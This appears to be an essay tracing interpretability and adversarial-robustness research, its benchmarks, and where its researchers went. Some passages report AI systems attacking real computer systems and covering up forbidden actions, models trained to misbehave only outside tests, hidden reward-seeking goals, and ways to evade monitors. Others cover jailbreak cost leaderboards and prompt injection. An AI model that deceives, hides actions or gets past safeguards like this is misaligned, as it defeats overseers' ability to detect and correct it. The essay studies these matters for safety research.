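An invented project shows how the team's procedure would apply here. The North Star is a safety test that developers can trust even when the model might recognise it as a test. For a proxy task, researchers could train a model to misbehave in 40% of real situations and never in tests, so they know the true rate in advance. Suppose that rewriting the tests to look more realistic reveals misbehaviour in 10% of cases, steering the model's activations reveals it in 32%, and an elaborate new method reveals it in 33%. The researchers would choose steering, because one more percentage point is not worth the extra work. They should also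 push the activations the same distance in random directions. If that alone produced misbehaviour in 15% of cases, much of the steering result might come from damage to the model.

Nobody knew the right answer for Sonnet 4.5, so the 8% can't be read as its true rate of misbehaviour. But it did show that the score of zero was wrong, and Anthropic most needed to know that before the release.

### Learning from sparse autoencoders

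The team's faith in proxy tasks came largely from a disappointment. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A common version describes an activation *x* as a sum of learned directions *d*<sub>i</sub>, each with a strength *f*<sub>i</sub> that is zero or more, and trains on two aims at once:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{minimise } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the second penalises using too many directions. λ sets the balance between them, and *b* is a constant. Researchers hoped each direction would stand for one concept.

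The team measured its progress by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activations from a given number of active directions. This score improved, but Nanda and colleagues found it hard to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. By their own account, they learned little in the first six months about whether the method produced a readable version of the activations.

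The team learned much more when it tried to use sparse autoencoders. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect something, such as a request for help with a crime. The team predicted that a probe built from a few sparse-autoencoder directions would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at *unlearning*, the attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

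Ordinary probes did well, and they take little compute to run. Nanda suggested running one on everything a model does and sending only the most suspicious 1% to a second, more compute-intensive model for checking, which would cut the compute needed for monitoring about a hundredfold. On requests disguised with jailbreaks, the team's probes scored 99.9% by one measure. He warned that this was less impressive than it sounded, because people had been attacking models' refusals for years but hardly anyone had yet had the chance to attack a monitor built from probes. Robustness researchers had seen many defences with excellent scores fail once people tried to break them.

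### When nobody knows what to look for

Sparse autoencoders did better in a contest much like the auditing game that Olah's group had been developing five years earlier. Anthropic had one team train a model with a hidden flaw, then gave four other teams the model and a sample of its training data. The model had learned to seek high scores from *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, even where those scores were wrong. It did this through 52 behaviours. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the four teams about one of these behaviours and asked what caused it.

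Most of the teams found the hidden goal. Nanda reports that a team with a sparse autoencoder won, and that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. There were only four teams, so that person's skill could have mattered as much as the tool. But the auditors had to find an answer that the organisers already knew, and nobody tested the explanation of the curve detectors that way.

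Two benchmarks from 2025 compared many more methods. *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, tests how well methods detect a given concept in text and steer a model to write about it. For steering, a language model gives separate marks from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instructions and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any mark is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other steering method, and simple methods that use the model's activations did best at detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

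*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, stays closer to the older aim of explaining how a model works. It covers four tasks and five models, and has two parts. The first compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The second compares methods for finding where the model stores an intermediate quantity that it needs for the answer. In the second part, a method that learns from labelled examples did best, and the directions from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues thought the results showed that the field had made real progress overall, and they set up a public leaderboard.

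Interpretability now had the measured tasks that Hendrycks and Woodside had complained it lacked. Researchers could use them to find out when a popular method performed worse than the alternatives, which the exploratory work of the Distill years could not easily show. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text without any extra training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a shortfall that Shone and Dunlap reported in their summary.

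However, AxBench specifies the concept each method must look for, whereas the auditing teams had to work out what was wrong. Olah had argued that interpretability could help find problems that nobody thinks to test for. A benchmark that names the target in advance doesn't test this ability, and will tend to favour probes and prompts over tools for exploration. Nanda partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that people who had always wanted sparse autoencoders for discovering the unexpected should be much happier with the results than people who had hoped they would make everything easier, though he thought the field had focused on them too much either way.

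### Objections to the new approach

Proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, as critics of the team pointed out in 2026. The team had advised people to look for weaknesses in their own proxies and replace any that stopped tracking the North Star. This advice is sensible but includes no method for noticing when a proxy has stopped working. Robustness researchers knew the faults of the perturbation limit by 2018 but mostly kept using it.

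The team's researchers choose a separate task for each project, which gives some protection against tuning methods to a single ranking. But results from different projects are hard to compare, and a researcher can pick a task that makes a favourite method look good. A shared leaderboard such as MIB's makes results easier to compare and limits the choice of task, but it gives researchers a single ranking to tune their methods to.

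*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, makes a different complaint. Interpretability work can be judged by whether people learned something about the model or by whether a safety score improved, and the post predicts that the score will become the main measure because it is easier to see. Researchers who work with a model's internals would then have to do extra work while competing against people who don't. Only the projects that win would survive, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

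The post's example comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns another model's activation into a written description, and a third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The describing and rebuilding models are trained together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which should force useful information into the text. On an automated benchmark, AI agents using these descriptions were better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the descriptions may include thoughts that aren't in the activation.

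As the post argues, an auditor could therefore benefit from the tool while understanding little about how the audited model works. The post's claim that the method may also fail at safety is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Descriptions that sometimes contain invented details can still provide good leads if someone checks them.

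Nanda had already answered part of the complaint when he told 80,000 Hours that a new technique may start out much worse than established ones, and that it is fine to publish it anyway if there is reason to think it will improve. The task used to test a technique doesn't have to be useful either. Its purpose is to give researchers objective evidence, which they need because most hypotheses are false and they can't reliably pick out the true ones by intuition. He gave the example of a paper he supervised, which explained how small networks perform a certain mathematical operation. A second paper found that the explanation was missing several important things, and a third found gaps in both.

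Other critics thought the team was aiming too low. A commenter on the announcement argued that nobody could have described the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and that researchers who insist on a plan for impact within ten years will miss discoveries of that kind. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The team accepted that some of Lindsey's exploratory work might not have succeeded if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start. It allowed for research driven by curiosity, as long as people set themselves a time limit and then checked their findings against something measurable.

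A commenter who had co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the safety community's reverence for Olah. If that is right, a few admired mentors, who probably kept newcomers thinking about risk, also kept many of them on one approach for too long.

The ambitious aim still has defenders. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He attributes most of the confusion in InceptionV1's later layers to weak tools and flaws in the model's design. The original team could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He reports that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in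 size or training data.

If he is right, the Google DeepMind team gave up too early on understanding whole networks. But he presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the BERT experiments showed that a neuron that looks easy to interpret can still mislead people. Nanda had allowed for this possibility in 2025. He wanted some researchers to keep trying for full understanding, but fewer than were doing so at the time.

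### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had the longest commitment to full understanding, made a similar change on 3 December 2026, a year after the Google DeepMind team's announcement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how they work together. It had now shifted substantially toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing what models think.

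Lindsey also gave reasons besides the difficulty of fully accounting for a model's mechanisms. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people wanted to know what the models had been thinking when they did it. Developers were also becoming less able to rely on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its steps, and OpenAI had found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2025 shutdown project, reading what the model wrote had been enough. If models do more of their thinking silently, simple baselines like that one will get weaker, and methods that examine a model's internals will outperform them more easily.

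Anthropic's researchers now take many of their problems from incidents in deployed models, so they are less likely than RobustBench's entrants to spend years on a threat that nobody faces. But this focus may lead them to neglect dangers that have not yet caused an incident, the kind Olah had most wanted interpretability to find.

Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Few outsiders can try to break a company's internal monitor unless the company gives them access, whereas anyone could download a model from RobustBench and attack it.

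## Robustness research after language models

Breaking a monitor like Anthropic's takes much the same skills as breaking an image defence, but the consequences are different. Fooling an image classifier produces a wrong label, while jailbreaking a language model may get someone the help with weapons or cyberattacks that companies train it to refuse. The harm depends on how much help the model can give. Jailbreaks mostly embarrassed companies when models could give little help with making weapons, but as models became more capable, a robustness failure could contribute to mass deaths.

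### Keeping dangerous help from attackers

In late 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued that safety researchers should take robustness more seriously. He thought AI could plausibly help people cause catastrophes, above all with biological weapons, so developers should train models to refuse such help. But attacks could overcome existing refusals, and ten years of research on image models suggested that the problem would not go away by itself. He still expected progress if researchers gave up the narrow threat models, as the organisers of the 2018 contest had wanted, and turned to language models.

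His figures also show how much a robustness score depends on the attack. One automated attack made GPT-4 misbehave in 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2 in 2.1%. Another succeeded in 42.5% of attempts on GPT-4 and 61% on Claude 2.

O'Gara accepted that the models of 2023 lacked key information about biological weapons, so he based his case on the capabilities he expected later models to have. That expectation has held up fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, describes a study in which non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, however. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in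 many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

He thought robustness should take up at most 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work. But he expected the field to grow enormously, and he worried that it had concentrated on a few subjects, mainly mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, that couldn't absorb the newcomers. Hendrycks and Woodside had said much the same about theoretical safety research a year earlier.

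The main objection was that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse without making models robust. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes other precautions that seemed considerably easier. It argues that a would-be bioterrorist needs extended expert advice, probably hundreds of answers. A developer could leave most of the dangerous biology out of its general model and offer a separate biology model only to customers who prove who they are.

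How well monitoring works depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If a company's monitoring has an independent 1% chance of catching each dangerous question, it will catch about 95% of attackers who ask 300 questions but only about 10% of those who ask ten. Redwood's side of the debate thought a handful of very good answers probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but conceded that this might be a crux.

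Neither proposal does much about models whose weights anyone can download, because users can strip out the refusals and switch off the monitors. O'Gara assumed that closed models would be more dangerous. The UK institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so good safeguards on closed models may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. A delay could still be very useful if governments and hospitals use it to prepare.

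### When models judge other models

The safety non-profit FAR.AI made a different argument, which doesn't need a human attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) starts from the fact that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on "helper" models to train or check it. A reward model is one such helper, and Hendrycks and Woodside had already warned that a system seeking high scores will exploit the scorer's mistakes. FAR.AI went further and rated how exposed each kind of plan is:

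| Plan for alignment | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating people, then amplifying the result step by step | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, including interpretability | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

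FAR.AI called these ratings subjective. The last row matters for comparing the two fields because it makes interpretability tools a possible target. A model usually can't rewrite its own weights, which partly protects tools that read them. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the tool detects no problems, they may produce a network that is still harmful in ways the tool misses. Interpretability researchers whose methods are used in training therefore face a robustness problem too.

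FAR.AI's best evidence that more capable helpers may still make exploitable errors came from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, and the attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit, since they are built only to beat opponents. However, a reward model that judges essays or computer code is very different from a Go program, so the result may not carry over.

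FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that someone would solve it only afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever would. It set a low bar for "solved", under which attackers may still cause losses but can't in practice cause a catastrophe.

Although FAR.AI argued that robustness was important, it did not call for many more people to work on it. It considered the area relatively crowded, with only modest progress, and advised newcomers to be selective. It added in a note that people focused on existential risk had paid robustness comparatively little attention, so some important parts might still be neglected. It was more excited about alignment methods that tolerate a faulty helper. Developers could keep helpers apart from the main system, or use several different kinds of helper so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. They could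 also periodically return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it with the corrected helper, which then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice.

Critics doubted that ordinary training on human feedback needs robust reward models. They argued that the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the main system is doing now, and that people can correct it as new errors appear. On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive but not especially dangerous. A defender replied that people can't supply corrections fast enough for a system that outperforms them, and that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might teach a system to hide it better. The critics seem right about today's everyday chatbots, which this training has made more useful and less offensive. Their argument is weaker when people can't recognise the errors, which is the case that worried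 FAR.AI.

### Two warnings from inside the field

By 2025 many robustness researchers had moved to language models, and some of them feared a second wasted decade. Carlini had warned alignment researchers not to repeat his field's history, and now the field itself seemed about to. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, set out the basic problem as a formula:

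$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here x is an input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, f is the model, and d<sub>out</sub> measures how far the output moves. δ\* is the largest change in the output that an attacker can cause. An attack shows that δ\* is at least as large as the change it produced, and a mathematical proof can show that δ\* is no larger than some limit.

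For small image perturbations, researchers know every term. C(x) is the pixel limit, d<sub>out</sub> records whether the label changed, and anyone can download the model f. For a language model, C(x) is usually any text. Companies often keep f behind a service and update it without notice. d<sub>out</sub> would have to measure harm, and people disagree about what counts as harmful.

Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, and argued that the problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Gradients help attackers much less with text than with images, because text comes in separate words. At the time, people working by hand still found worse failures than automated attacks, so a defence could look strong simply because the attack used to test it was weak.

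Researchers had also lost the check behind Carlini's grey squares. No image defence should survive an attacker who can change the image without limit, so if one did, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out that this inference no longer held for language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often failed against them.

Scoring is unreliable too, because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues gave the extreme example of a defence that runs the same judge on its own answers and blocks any that it labels harmful. This defence gets a perfect score but still fails wherever the judge is wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven small models, found that the models' ranking depended on how success was measured.

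Schwinn and colleagues blamed the lost decade on researchers' misaligned objectives. Researchers had pursued better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. Schwinn and colleagues expected outsiders to expose fewer faulty defences this time, because attacking a large language model takes much more time and computing power.

Schwinn and colleagues proposed simpler, more measurable objectives. Researchers could study one narrow behaviour at a time, such as using slurs when told to, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a key only in response to a secret input. They would then know that a successful attack exists and could recognise it without a judge. The group also called for public leaderboards, and wanted academics to work on open models and reviewers to care more about comparable results than about records.

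Rando and colleagues asked that every paper state its purpose. A paper that exposes a real vulnerability can be valuable even without an exact definition of the harm, provided the danger is clear. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should address a formal, well-defined part of the problem, like the one the perturbation limit once provided.

More benchmarks may seem a strange remedy for a field that cared too much about benchmarks. Schwinn and colleagues would say that the old numbers were unreliable, which is true of the years before RobustBench. But RobustBench already met most of their requests, and its researchers still spent years on a problem with little connection to catastrophe. Better measurement exposes false claims but doesn't establish whether the task is worth doing. A student could work on slurs for years without considering biological weapons.

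Schwinn and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They granted that simplified tasks could widen the gap between research and real threats, and that people had found simple weaknesses by hand that automated attacks had missed. They presented their approach as a complement to work on real systems, which is reasonable as long as somebody does that work.

### Better defences, for some models

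Both papers mentioned as a reason for hope that a language model gives a defender more to inspect than an image classifier, which produces only a single label. A language model has to write out its harmful answer, so a second model can read the request and the reply and stop the exchange. Companies have since built several layers of such protection.

The UK institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The experts had still broken every system they had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

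The institute attributed these gains to companies' efforts, since more capable models were hardly any safer. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, a correlation of roughly 31%. Ren and colleagues would count that as low, so work that improves this kind of robustness is probably not just capability research labelled as safety research.

FAR.AI returned to the subject in July 2026 with a ranking in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks:

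| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI called its standard a minimum and said that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. The test left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, and the history of image defences suggests this is a large omission. Other results from 2026 support FAR.AI's caution. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that worked on the best-defended systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three Anthropic models resisted most attacks but failed under sustained automated attacks, and that newer versions were not always more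 robust.

Even so, the results changed the mind of Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who had worked on robustness for a decade and had mostly thought the problem unsolvable. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard, he said that defenders now seemed to have the advantage in one task, stopping language models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. An attacker has to make the model understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than making a classifier output the wrong label.

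He was less hopeful about subjects with many legitimate uses, especially computer security, where attackers and defenders can use the same code. He also said that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, and he announced $2 million in grants to make such models safer. The two cheaper entries in the table show that closed access alone does not guarantee good safeguards either. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 98% to 100% of tests.

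The newest scores are low but not negligible. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 78 model releases kept by the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may not yield much, but a determined attacker still has a fair chance of getting past the safeguards.

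### Who does the work now

In the RobustBench years, university groups and company researchers could do nearly everything with public models and a shared dataset. The best-defended systems now belong to a few companies, which do much of the defensive work themselves and let selected outsiders attack the defences. The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI. Non-profits and specialist companies publish a growing number of rankings. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under attack, while still answering harmless ones. Academic groups often study smaller open models that they can afford to run.

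These groups still don't share a standard of success. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

The methods are familiar from work on images. FAR.AI runs the same attacks on every model and publishes a ranking, as RobustBench did, and Rando's co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many image defences. But to build its leaderboard, FAR.AI had to decide which kinds of mass harm to test for, who might attempt them and how much money such a person might have. Researchers who limited changes to an image to 8/255 per pixel had no reason to consider these questions. Robustness research does much better on the attention test when the system under attack could help someone kill large numbers of people.

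The change of subject probably wasn't the only cause. Safety funders were also asking for this work by 2025, when Open Philanthropy listed adversarial machine learning first in its call for proposals. FAR.AI and the UK institute exist to work on AI risks, so their staff may already have cared about catastrophe. The new work also doesn't cover every danger. Most of the new rankings measure protection against a human attacker, as GARD did, and a researcher can spend years on jailbreaks without asking whether a reward model is training another system to deceive.

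Contributing has also become harder for outsiders than it was with RobustBench. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it to them.

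## Where the authors of three founding papers went

Some of the people who now test language models learned their methods on small photographs. Three lists of names give some evidence on whether such people also came to work on catastrophic risk. The lists come from the RobustBench paper, which has eight authors; the bird-or-bicycle contest, which had six organisers; and *Zoom In*, the first of the Circuits articles, which has six authors.

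### Who counts

A person counts as working on catastrophic risk only if, after the paper, they held a job or co-wrote research with that risk among its stated subjects. A job at an AI company is not enough, nor is general work on robustness, jailbreaks or interpretability. "Main work" means the risk was central to what the person did for some period, and "some work" means at least one study. "Unclear" does not mean "no", because it covers people who work on related problems and people whose later work is too little known to classify.

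| Paper | Person | Role at the time | Later work and posts | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Francesco Croce | Doctoral student, Tübingen | Robustness of models that handle images and text; assistant professor at Aalto University since 2025 | Unclear |
| RobustBench | Maksym Andriushchenko | Doctoral student, EPFL (Lausanne) | Leads a safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Main work |
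| RobustBench | Vikash Sehwag | Doctoral student, Princeton | Safety of generative models at Sony AI; tests of dangerous behaviour | Some work |
| RobustBench | Edoardo Debenedetti | Master's student, EPFL | Security of AI agents; doctorate at ETH Zurich, then the AI Sequrity Company | Unclear |
| RobustBench | Nicolas Flammarion | Professor, EPFL | Jailbreaks, among other subjects | Unclear |
| RobustBench | Mung Chiang | Dean of engineering, Purdue | Became Purdue's president in 2023 | Unclear |
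| RobustBench | Prateek Mittal | Professor, Princeton | Co-wrote a 2024 paper on managing AI risk | Unclear |
| RobustBench | Matthias Hein | Professor, Tübingen | Still publishing on robust vision models in 2025 | Unclear |
| Contest | Tom Brown | Engineer, Google Brain | Lead author of the GPT-3 paper; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Unclear |
| Contest | Catherine Olsson | Engineer, Google Brain | AI risk grants at Open Philanthropy, then Anthropic | Main work |
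| Contest | Nicholas Carlini | Researcher, Google Brain | Attacks on language models; joined Anthropic in 2025 | Some work |
| Contest | Chiyuan Zhang | Researcher, Google | How language models memorise their training data | Unclear |
| Contest | Ian Goodfellow | Team leader, Google Brain | Apple, then DeepMind from 2022 | Unclear |
| Contest | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center; US government adviser; joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 | Main work |
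| *Zoom In* | Chris Olah | Team leader, OpenAI | Leads interpretability research at Anthropic | Main work |
| *Zoom In* | Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Interpretability, now at Goodfire | Unclear |
| *Zoom In* | Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | Image generation at OpenAI | Unclear |
| *Zoom In* | Shan Carter | OpenAI | Interpretability at Anthropic | Unclear |
| *Zoom In* | Ludwig Schubert | OpenAI | Lead author of the article on high-low frequency detectors | Unclear |
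| *Zoom In* | Michael Petrov | OpenAI | Lead author of another Circuits article | Unclear |

At least two of the eight RobustBench authors, three of the six contest organisers and one of the six *Zoom In* authors did some work on catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the other fourteen people did, so the true numbers could be much higher.

Some of the marks also depend on the rule. Carlini is marked "some work" because he co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which rates research problems by how much solving them would reduce the risk of permanent catastrophes. Brown helped found a company that many people join because of AI risk, but he is best known for building large models. Under a looser rule that counted anyone on Anthropic's interpretability team, Carter would be in the same group as Olah.

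### Worried before they started

Two of the contest's organisers made catastrophic risk their main work, and both were thinking about AI's long-term effects before the contest began. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *PhD or programming?*, an interview with Olsson, weeks after the contest opened. She said she had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience because she found it slow and solitary, and had then taken a job at OpenAI. Machine learning offered good pay and prestige, and many of her friends worried about the long-term impact of AI, so she wanted to work somewhere people discussed it. At OpenAI she found that very few people anywhere were thinking seriously about the long term, and she decided to keep the subject in mind as she planned her career. She joined Goodfellow's adversarial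 machine learning team at Google Brain only after making that decision.

Brown's case is less certain. Before the contest, he co-wrote a paper with Christiano on training systems from human preferences, in which people watched pairs of clips of a simulated leg and picked the better backflip. He had therefore worked on an alignment problem, but the paper doesn't show that he feared a catastrophe.

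So half of the organisers had a connection to alignment before they wrote the contest rules. Their later careers are weak evidence on whether robustness changes what people worry about, but it did attract some people who were already worried. Olsson said it attracted her because she thought image classifiers had failed to learn the concepts people wanted them to, and that powerful systems built in a similar way would need this fixed first.

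She also recommended the field to others. It had an agreed set of questions and tools, so a student early in a doctorate could start work on attacks and defences more easily than in a less established subject. But she warned that the field would soon have to move beyond small changes to images. The interview came with a written guide for engineers who wanted to work on AI safety, Olsson (2018), *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*. Anyone who followed it into robustness already had some interest in AI safety and was using the field as a way into technical work.

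Daniel Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism. He left a Stanford doctorate after two weeks and joined OpenAI's safety team, and he later led Redwood Research's project on unrestricted attackers. A count of robustness researchers who care about catastrophe would include him, but he had that concern years before the project.

Olsson's career included both adversarial robustness and interpretability. By 2020 she was making grants for Open Philanthropy. She told Collins that year that the risk of technological accidents threatens everyone collectively (*Catherine Olsson ’08*, 2020). She then joined Anthropic, where she was lead author of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), one of the best-known interpretability papers on language models. LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers, still listed her there in March 2026.

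Olah also had safety in mind when he began his paper, as his 2019 discussions with Hubinger show. Of the four people in the table who went on to work mainly on catastrophic risk, only Andriushchenko has no record of earlier concern about it.

### From image perturbations to language models

Croce and colleagues gave other reasons for their work on RobustBench. They wrote that small perturbations were still interesting for their uses in security, interpretability, reusing trained models for new tasks, and generalisation, none of which concerned catastrophe.

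Five of the eight, Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag, Debenedetti and Flammarion, moved to language models together. In 2024 they and seven others published JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks that get past a model's refusals (ML Anthology, *Croce, Francesco*). As in their earlier work, they built a standard test that anyone can run. This suggests that the arrival of capable language models led a whole group of robustness researchers to change subject at once, whatever each of them thought about AI risk.

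Andriushchenko went furthest into AI safety. He joined the ELLIS Institute in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment, and Coefficient Giving awarded him $1,000,000 for it, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). He also led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026 and took part in attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic models to find their weaknesses, according to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. He mentors newcomers to the field. His interests still include adversarial robustness, along with dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and monitoring, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*.

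None of this shows when he began to worry about AI. He may have been worried before RobustBench and kept it out of his papers. But he learned the field from people who gave other reasons for their work in print, and in an EPFL article he credited two of his RobustBench co-authors, Flammarion and Hein, with shaping his taste in research. Of everyone on the three author lists, he is the most likely to have entered through robustness and come to catastrophic risk later.

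Sehwag's case depends on one study he co-wrote, *PropensityBench* (2025). Its 5,874 tasks in biology, chemistry, computer security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) test whether the model chooses to do something dangerous when it has the tools. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the dangerous option 79% of the time. Measuring what a model is inclined to do goes beyond the usual subject of robustness.

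Debenedetti stayed closer to security. He describes his subject on his homepage, *Edoardo Debenedetti*, as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. One of his defences tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a stranger can't take control of the agent. Prompt injection matters to anyone who gives an agent access to their email, but the harm is usually theft or fraud. Even so, his benchmark AgentDojo won $50,000 in a competition hosted by the Center for AI Safety, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025).

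Andriushchenko, who went on to AI safety, had doctoral funding from Google and from Open Philanthropy's fellowship for AI researchers. Debenedetti, who went on to security, had a Swiss cyber-defence fellowship. The funders may not have influenced these choices, since students apply for money that suits their plans. Debenedetti had chosen cyber-defence before he won the fellowship, and EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS* records that he had done an internship with the organisation that offered it during his master's degree.

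Croce is the hardest to classify. On his own page, *Francesco Croce*, he says he studies jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, especially for safe AI systems, and he co-wrote a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate a computer. He also studies whether AI systems "align" with human perception, which, according to Aalto University, means things like captioning images correctly. That is a different question from whether a system pursues what people intend.

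### Two robustness professors at OpenAI

Aleksander Mądry and Zico Kolter, leading robustness researchers who did not co-write any of the three papers, both received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and later held safety posts at OpenAI.

Mądry's 2017 paper mentioned self-driving cars and malware. In 2023, as OpenAI's head of preparedness, he told a US Senate forum about the company's approach to safety "with a specific focus on catastrophic risk" (Mądry 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*). He had set up the team that evaluated OpenAI's models for such risks, according to Palazzolo (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*).

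Mądry held the post for less than a year. In 2024 OpenAI moved him to what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a very important research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's search for another head of preparedness, described Mądry's new role as related to AI reasoning. He has since left the company to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, as AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI* reports. The result of the destination test therefore depends on the date as well as the person, since Mądry would have been recorded as working on catastrophic risk in late 2023 and on economics after he left OpenAI.

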